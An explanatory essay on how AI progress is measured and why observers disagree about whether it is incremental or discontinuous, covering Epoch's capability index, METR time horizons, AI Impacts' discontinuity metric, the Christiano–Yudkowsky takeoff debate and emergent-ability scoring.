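# Why observers disagree about whether AI progress is incremental or discontinuous

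## What "incremental" and "discontinuous" mean

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is incremental if it comes in small, steady improvements, and discontinuous if it comes in leaps. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement over which to expect back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution spread over decades and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected one that might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. The distinction matters partly because gradual progress would give governments and researchers time to study weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. People now also use the two words to describe the models that AI companies release every few months.

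In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (November 2026), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison counted three "inflection points". Late in 2025, coding agents (AI models set up to write and run code on their own) began to get most of Willison's everyday problems right. By summer 2026, some models could reach almost any clearly defined goal by working persistently with the right tools, and in the autumn models became good at 3D modelling and game design. Yet when the research organisation Epoch AI plotted its index of the best available models, using data from 1 September 2026, the index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

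The two accounts single out different models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the models behind Willison's first inflection point, both scored just under 150 on Epoch's index. Neither set a record, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025. The clearest departure from the line came later, with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The September line gives about 168 for that date, so the model arrived roughly five months early. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable and "just one data point". Fable 5.2 is also the only model Willison could not classify, either as a fourth inflection point or as "just another incremental improvement".

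### Models, training and benchmarks

All of these systems are language models, which are very large networks of adjustable numbers that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers set the numbers by training. A program feeds the network a passage, compares the prediction with the text that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Training at scale means using a bigger network, more text and more computing power.

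Pretraining loss is the model's average error on this prediction task during the first, general phase of training. The error for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers scale training up, which is one reason some observers find AI progress so regular. However, observers cannot directly infer from the loss which things a model can do.

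For that, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems and the percentage a model gets right. A benchmark separates models poorly when they all score near 0% or near 100%, and good models eventually score near the top of most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score for each model. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful.

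A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, when Epoch's straight line begins.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an advance a leap may be claiming that a measured level of performance jumped, that the rate of progress changed, that a new kind of ability appeared, or that forecasters got it wrong. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

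A jump in level, or a discontinuity in the strict sense, is an advance that puts a stated measure far above what its past trend predicted. Progress can then continue at the same rate as before.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a jump. A car that speeds up from 60 to 140 kilometres an hour still passes over every metre of the road. Epoch's figures contain a trend break. The slope is about 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the frontier since reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a blogger's running thread of notes, likewise describes a slope that roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived and was roughly constant before and after.

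Jumps and trend breaks can also occur together, as they do in Epoch's figures. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts at about 137, while the line for other models is at about 133. With only a handful of models, a jump and a trend break are hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several shapes to the data, including a single straight line, several smoothly accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allow for a shift in level as well as a change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew a graph of Anthropic's models from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and tried different trend lines on the same points. A jump alone did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. dprkay had expected something like this before drawing it,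 a reminder that the choice of line can depend a lot on who chooses it.

A qualitative change is the appearance of an ability or use that was absent before, regardless of how scores changed. Willison (2026) mostly means this kind of change in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, which calls the models of November 2025 "incremental improvements" on their predecessors but says they crossed "an invisible line", beyond which coding agents were reliable enough for daily work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, made the stronger claim that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" 2025 and basically did afterwards. An observer can therefore call the same release both incremental and an inflection point without contradiction, because the first term describes the model and the second describes what people could do with it.

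AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, argues that a qualitative change is not automatically an infinitely large discontinuity, even though going from none to some is more progress than in all of earlier history. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number of those scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, but that change was unimportant. The group also argues that if a new ability were important, some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. The coding agents of 2025 are a difficult case for that argument, because programmers' habits changed while the ECI, the broadest index of capability, did not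 jump. But the ECI is based on test results, and a good record of what programmers produced per day would be a fairer measure.

Surprise is a separate matter, because it depends on what the observer expected. Epoch published its September line with a range meant to contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. Fable 5.2 scored about 174, roughly the top of the range for 9 November. A forecaster who trusted the line would have been mildly surprised. One who thought AI was already speeding up AI research might not have been surprised, and one who had expected progress to stall in 2025 would have been astonished by the straight line itself.

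### Measuring a jump in years

Of the four claims, the jump in level has the most exact definition. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, a single advance delivered at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation. Take the gain since the last data point, divide it by the yearly rate of past progress, and subtract the years that actually went by:

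size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years it puts progress ahead of the previous trend. In its example, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year stood at 600, and five years later a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". It estimates that a chess program released in 2007 was slightly more than five years ahead of its trend.

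The calculation requires choosing a measure first. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from raw cotton, AI Impacts lists several, including the amount a gin can process per minute in perfect conditions, the amount users process per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of injured workers. A new machine could cause a large jump in one of these measures and barely change another. Many silly measures also jump all the time, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, one of AI Impacts' examples. The group therefore tries to use only measures of natural interest, which it has to pick by judgement.

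Someone must also decide what the past trend was. Suppose that a measure stood at 100 in 1900, at 110 in 1960 and at 200 in 1980, and that an invention then took it to 300 in 1990. The size of the jump depends on where the trend starts and on whether it is a straight line or an exponential, that is, growth by a constant percentage. (For an exponential the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.)

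| Past trend, up to 1980 | Size of the 1990 discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Straight line since 1900 | 70 years |
| Exponential since 1900 | 37 years |
| Straight line since 1960 | 12 years |
| Exponential since 1960 | Under 4 years |

With the last of these trends, the invention would not make AI Impacts' list. The group's researchers judge such cases by eye, with a few rules of thumb. They lean towards an exponential when the shape is ambiguous, and they accept a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. This second rule in effect separates a discontinuity from a trend break, so nobody can tell which has occurred when the first surprising point appears. They also mark a discontinuity as "robust" only if it departs from a clear trend, since a point that misses a line through sparse, scattered data should not be very surprising.

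Because AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress, the same advance counts for less in a field that was already moving fast. Ten years at the recent pace of Epoch's index would be 140 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2 is about 48. The ten-year threshold that AI Impacts chose for ships and explosives is therefore nearly useless for identifying leaps between one AI model and the next, where being even one year ahead would be a lot.

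### Continuous, fast and predictable

Many people hear "continuous" and think of something slow that they could see coming. Neither follows.

A quantity that doubles every year has no discontinuity and no trend break, because its curve never jumps and its growth rate never changes. After ten years it is 1,024 times its starting size, and half of that size was added in the tenth year. Anyone who needs a fixed amount of time to react will find the last stretch very fast, even though the growth is smooth.

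An S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off at a ceiling, is just as continuous but much harder to extrapolate. Consider two S-curves that both start at 1 and at first nearly double each year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they stand at 7.5 and 7.9, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, so the early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. After ten years they stand at 91 and 506.

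A quantity might stay flat for two years, rise by 10 units overnight, stay flat for two more years and rise by 10 again. Mathematically, this staircase is discontinuous at every step, but it is very easy to predict after a few steps. AI Impacts' formula gives it a score of zero because each step delivers two years of average progress after a two-year wait. The group says that a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of expected progress all at once would not count as a discontinuity either. The frontier of AI is also a staircase, since the record can only change when a company releases a model. Thirteen reasoning models set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, and the straight line runs through those steps.

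### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Much of this vocabulary comes from a dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher known for early work on training AI with human feedback. Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then argued with Christiano directly. There is a transcript of their exchange.

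Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are competing to make useful AI, someone will build the slightly worse version first, and it will already have large effects. Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even the "gradual" side is forecasting unprecedented economic upheaval. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave abrupt change about a one-in-three chance.

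Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that their effects will be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical and produced next to no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky's favourite case is the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain led to spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for technology, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and so are unlikely to miss an enormous gain that is easy to get. This is a good reason to distrust the chimpanzee analogy but a weaker reason to expect smooth progress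 because, as Yudkowsky points out, nobody has measured how usefulness depends on the underlying AI technology.

Yudkowsky also argues that there is "always some step of the process" that is continuous on some level, and that people can find it afterwards and say the change had precedents. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely at the time. A minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Later someone works out the right scale and finds that the rate was steady all along.

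This counts against anyone who takes comfort from a smooth curve drawn after the event, and equally against anyone who picks a threshold after the event and calls crossing it a leap. Epoch's index is partly open to the objection because Epoch refits all the scores together as new results come in, but the September 2026 line existed two months before Fable 5.2 and so was a real forecast. Christiano's test avoids the objection because it names its measure in advance. Yudkowsky rejects the test because he expects world output to stay on its usual path, with regulation holding back most uses of AI, until the world ends abruptly. On that view, ordinary growth figures can't show which of the two is correct. A four-year doubling of world output would count heavily against Yudkowsky, but the lack of one so far counts against neither.

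## How the choice of scale changes the size of a leap

Suppose three successive AI models can finish 1, 2 and 4 tasks an hour. The second upgrade is twice as large as the first when measured in tasks per hour. It is half as large when measured in minutes saved per task, because the time per task falls from 60 minutes to 30 and then to 15. The two upgrades are equal when measured in doublings of speed. All three descriptions are correct and put the models in the same order, but which upgrade looks like the leap depends on the scale.

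### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rate the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by seeing which mineral scratches which, so diamond (10) is harder than corundum (9), and corundum is harder than topaz (8). The difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than the difference between corundum and topaz, but both are one point on the scale. Geologists could replace the numbers with any other rising series without losing information.

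On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit. The zero point is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

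Calling an upgrade a big leap means comparing one difference with others, which requires at least an interval scale. AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities also requires one, because it divides a gain by the usual yearly gain. Taking the logarithm of the measure before calculating these differences can change the answer a lot, as it did for the imaginary invention of 1990.

### Why capability may have no such scale

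Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of general AI capability is known to be an interval scale. Anyone who infers capability from a number makes two inferences, from the number to the ability the test measures, and from that ability to whatever they care about. Both connections can be loose and still support a ranking, so a student who beats another on a maths test is probably better at maths. But comparing the sizes of gaps requires both connections to be nearly as exact as a physical law. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, all else being equal, but nobody thinks that running 10% faster makes a player 10% better at football.

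Lewis applies this to each common measure of AI. The percentage of correct answers on a benchmark is a ratio scale of correct answers, but not of usefulness. For an aircraft's autopilot, only the last fraction of a per cent may matter, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world with a success rate of a few per cent. One more point on a benchmark can therefore add almost any amount of useful ability, depending on the task and on where the point falls on the scale.

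Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a firmer basis because they convert exactly into the odds of winning. Lewis accepts them for chess, where being good at the game is nearly the same as winning it. But most work has no opponent. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming. Pretraining loss is also exact, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence without being proportional to it.

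This argument rests on missing evidence, so it doesn't prove that an interval scale of capability is impossible. Lewis points out that temperature measurement was once in a similar state. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, so a scale based on one differs systematically from a scale based on the other. Physicists needed a long time to develop the theory and the instruments together.

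### How Epoch's index sets its intervals

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is a benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models become more capable. The link function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is an S-shaped curve. It equals one half when x is zero, so a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

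A program finds the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce the benchmark scores, which are the only data. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presented the original version, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the whole scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch therefore had to choose the zero and the size of a point. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in these two choices, and the ECI is an interval scale like them if the equation is right.

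The equation can also be solved for capability:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The size of an advance depends on whether it is measured in benchmark scores or in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because the two are related by a logistic curve. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles whose curve has a slope of 0.21, a rise from 50% to 73% corresponds to about 4.8 ECI points, as does a rise from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. The first rise adds 23 percentage points and the last adds 7, but they count as equal advances in ECI because the curve flattens near the top. The conversion also depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08, so a model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

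Ho and colleagues expected scores to rise in proportion to capability except where a benchmark is much too easy or too hard, and they chose the S-curve as a simple, smooth approximation. They also tried the unsmoothed version, a straight slope with flat ends. On that curve, going from 88% to 95% is less than a third as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. The straight version accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve for 86.4%, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the intervals that Epoch publishes.

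The effect on the finished index is smaller than this suggests. A model that scores 95% on one benchmark usually scores somewhere in the middle on a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree, and Epoch AI excludes any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Lewis accepts that a different link function would mostly change the small gaps between neighbouring models.

Lewis's more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If models' scores start rising faster, the models may be improving faster, or the newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply. The equation can distinguish these cases only because it fixes the shape in advance. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the fit would recover only the order of the models. This matters in practice because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and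 Lewis thinks sharper separation could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Psychologists have met the same problem when joining tests for different school years into one scale, where children's learning can appear to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. But it maintains that the scale is linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This fairly describes how the equation works, but the claim that the two rises are equally impressive has no independent support, because nobody has a separate measure of impressiveness to compare with the index.

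### How METR turns tasks into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The current set has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR estimates the times it has not measured, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

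Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that a program fits to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task and t is the time a human takes to do it. The program fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Together, h and β determine the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for instance, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

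This is nearly the same equation as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures difficulty in time instead of inferring it from the models' scores. Its results are therefore in minutes, which have a true zero and are easy to understand.

The logarithms turn steady gains in tasks solved into exponential gains in hours. A test might have sixteen tasks, where the first takes a human one second and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before, up to about nine hours. A model that solves one more task than its predecessor scores 6.25 percentage points higher and has twice the horizon. If every new model solves one more task, a graph shows the scores rising in a straight line while the horizons curve steeply upwards. Lewis found a similar pattern in METR's real tasks, where each additional 6 percentage points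 of tasks solved went with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

The exponential depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, so it isn't just an effect of the formula. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR considers the horizon meaningless for a set of tasks if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On the original tasks, doubling the length multiplies those odds by about 1.8 on average.

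Lewis proposes that the exponential comes from human completion times, which seem to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. Small differences in ability therefore produce large differences in time. For example, METR's own engineers completed tasks drawn from their everyday work about ten times faster than the people METR hired to be timed on them, but few would conclude that the engineers were ten times as able. If Lewis is right, each doubling of the horizon is about the same step in ability, so steady improvement appears on METR's graph as exponential growth in hours.

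### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.5. On METR's current figures, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Lewis uses this example to show that minutes of horizon can't be an interval scale of capability. If they were, this one upgrade would have advanced AI further than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

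Comparing the upgrade with earlier progress on other scales requires a starting point, such as GPT-4 from March 2023. The horizons must all come from the same version of METR's data, since METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and fixed an error in its curve fitting in March. Before the March correction, METR's estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 870 minutes for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI scored the same three models at 126.19, 149.97 and 154.98. The last column of the table gives the result of AI Impacts' formula when the past trend is a straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 on each scale.

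| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Upgrade as a share of earlier gain | Time ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of horizon | 316.5 | 550 | 174% | 4.5 years |
| Doublings of horizon | 6.5 | 1.4 | 22% | 5 months |
| ECI points | 23.78 | 5.01 | 21% | 4 months |

The conclusion is the same with the corrected horizons. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, and the correction changed early models' horizons less than recent ones', so the upgrade is still about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was a leap for AI as a whole, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.07 on Epoch's index two months earlier.

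The result in minutes is less remarkable than it sounds, because any upgrade that more than doubles the horizon adds more minutes than all earlier upgrades combined. The upgrade from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also did this, raising the horizon from 114 to 289 minutes in METR's original data. Ordinary exponential growth can produce a series of such upgrades, and an observer counting in minutes could call each one the greatest leap ever.

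The choice of scale can even change which of two leaps is larger. METR originally estimated time horizons of 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. In minutes, the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 25 times as large as the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In doublings, it was slightly smaller, at 4.7 compared with 5.2. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, the later leap was about 1.6 times as large, though they had little data on the older models.

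The size of the Opus 4.6 upgrade also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. At an 80% success rate, according to Lewis, the gain in minutes was only about 40% of everything before it. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had published cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models moved by 5 to 10%. On those figures the upgrade no longer exceeds all earlier progress. Almost the whole difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.)

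In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR also tried about a dozen other curves and methods, several of which predicted held-out results about as well as the usual one. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

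### How far the objection reaches

These changes of scale don't affect how models rank. Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 in minutes, doublings and ECI points, and it would stay ahead under any rescaling that preserves order. The claim that models keep getting better depends only on that order, so it doesn't require an interval scale.

Some comparisons of size also remain valid. Lewis thinks people can often rank gaps by size even when they can't measure them. Lewis's example is that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. By that standard, the gap from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is very probably larger than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Only the scale in minutes gives the opposite answer, and almost nobody who has used the three models would accept that answer.

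The agreement between doublings and ECI points is some evidence that both measure something real. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, a doubling is closer to 3.6 points on both stretches in the table. However, the two measures rely on similar kinds of test and nearly the same equation, so they could share an error.

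Doublings are not a perfectly even scale either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Nearly half of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range. Without those doublings, the upgrade to Opus 4.6 would be roughly two fifths of the remaining distance instead of one fifth of the full distance, which is still much less than 174%.

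An error that made all of METR's human times too long by the same factor would matter less, because every horizon would shrink by that factor and the relative sizes of the upgrades would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. That estimate could still be distorted if the people who completed the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possibility that remains untested.

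Managers deciding whether to trust a model with a day's work have a reason to take minutes at face value, since the step from about 5 hours to 12 may well matter more to them than the step from 4 minutes to 8. But METR discourages this reading. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily job. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people METR timed knew less about them than someone doing the equivalent job would. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so even within METR's own set, human time is a rough guide to whether a model will succeed.

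The newest models are even harder to place on a scale. METR regards time-horizon figures above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Money as a measure

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. Economic measures also need less interpretation. It isn't obvious whether an ECI of 300 should matter to anyone, but everyone understands why a doubling of unemployment would. World output, which Christiano used to define a gradual takeoff, has the same advantage.

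But these figures depend on much besides the models. Companies can subsidise their prices, customers take time to change how they work, and a cheap rival can reduce what people will pay for a model that hasn't changed. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see. Even in programming, the link between model capability and productivity is loose. METR's studies found that AI slowed programmers by about 20% when the horizon was about one hour and, with many caveats, sped them up by about 20% when it was about five. An economic measure can show that AI has changed people's work, but a jump in it may come months after the model that made the change possible, or may result from a price cut.

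## Whether emergent abilities disappear when the tests are re-scored

The rule used to score a benchmark can make the same answers look like steady or sudden progress. A long sum with one wrong digit might score zero, or it might get a point for each correct digit. In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether all-or-nothing scoring explained why language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew.

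### The abilities reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no improvement.

One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

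Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how hard these rises were to predict. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell when a word is used in two different senses. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

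These results are old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and three-digit addition no longer distinguishes frontier models. The curves also had few points. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. There is no model between the last two, so nobody can tell whether the rise was sudden or spread over the thirteenfold increase in size.

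Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring method explained the jumps. For six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, they measured the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers. The loss fell as the models grew, even at sizes where the scores stayed near chance, so the models were improving in a way the scores didn't show. But they concluded that scoring was at best part of the explanation. Multiple-choice tasks also showed jumps, although they have no long answer to get partly right, and so did three tasks with written answers, even when scored with partial credit.

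### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion about scoring into a mathematical model that makes predictions. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

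| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 20 | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the number of completed tasks rises about seventyfold.

The general version starts from the loss on each token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit). Schaeffer and colleagues assume that this loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. For an answer that is L tokens long, they get:

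chance that one token is right: p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

chance that the whole answer is right: p^L

average number of wrong tokens: L(1 − p)

Here c and α are constants, and α is negative, so p approaches 1 as the model grows. All-or-nothing marking follows the second formula, so scores appear to rise more sharply when answers are longer. The number of wrong tokens follows the third formula, L(1 − p), so it falls smoothly as the model grows.

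Small tests make the rise look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero about 92% of the time, and an observer would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

Gaps between the models tested can also make steady progress look abrupt. If each new model halves the error rate per step, starting from 20%, success on the 20-step task rises quickly but not abruptly, from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see the ability appear from almost nothing. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last was 26 times as large as the one before it.

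The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. In the extreme case of dependence, a model gets either every step right or every step wrong. An accuracy of 80% per step then gives 80% on the whole task, and all-or-nothing marking adds no jump. The formula also doesn't apply to a model that can go back and correct its mistakes.

### Three tests of the explanation

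For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues collected the GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems and marked them in two ways. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer (the token edit distance), performance improved smoothly. They then generated more problems and found that even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the marking produced the sharp rise, because only the marking changed and the predictions could have failed.

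Many other models were private, so the second test used published BIG-Bench results. If an ability really appears at a certain size, it should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. But at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, Exact String Match and Multiple Choice Grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Exact String Match requires the whole answer to be right. Multiple Choice Grade gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise.

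The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics overall, although BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also re-scored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the sudden rises disappeared.

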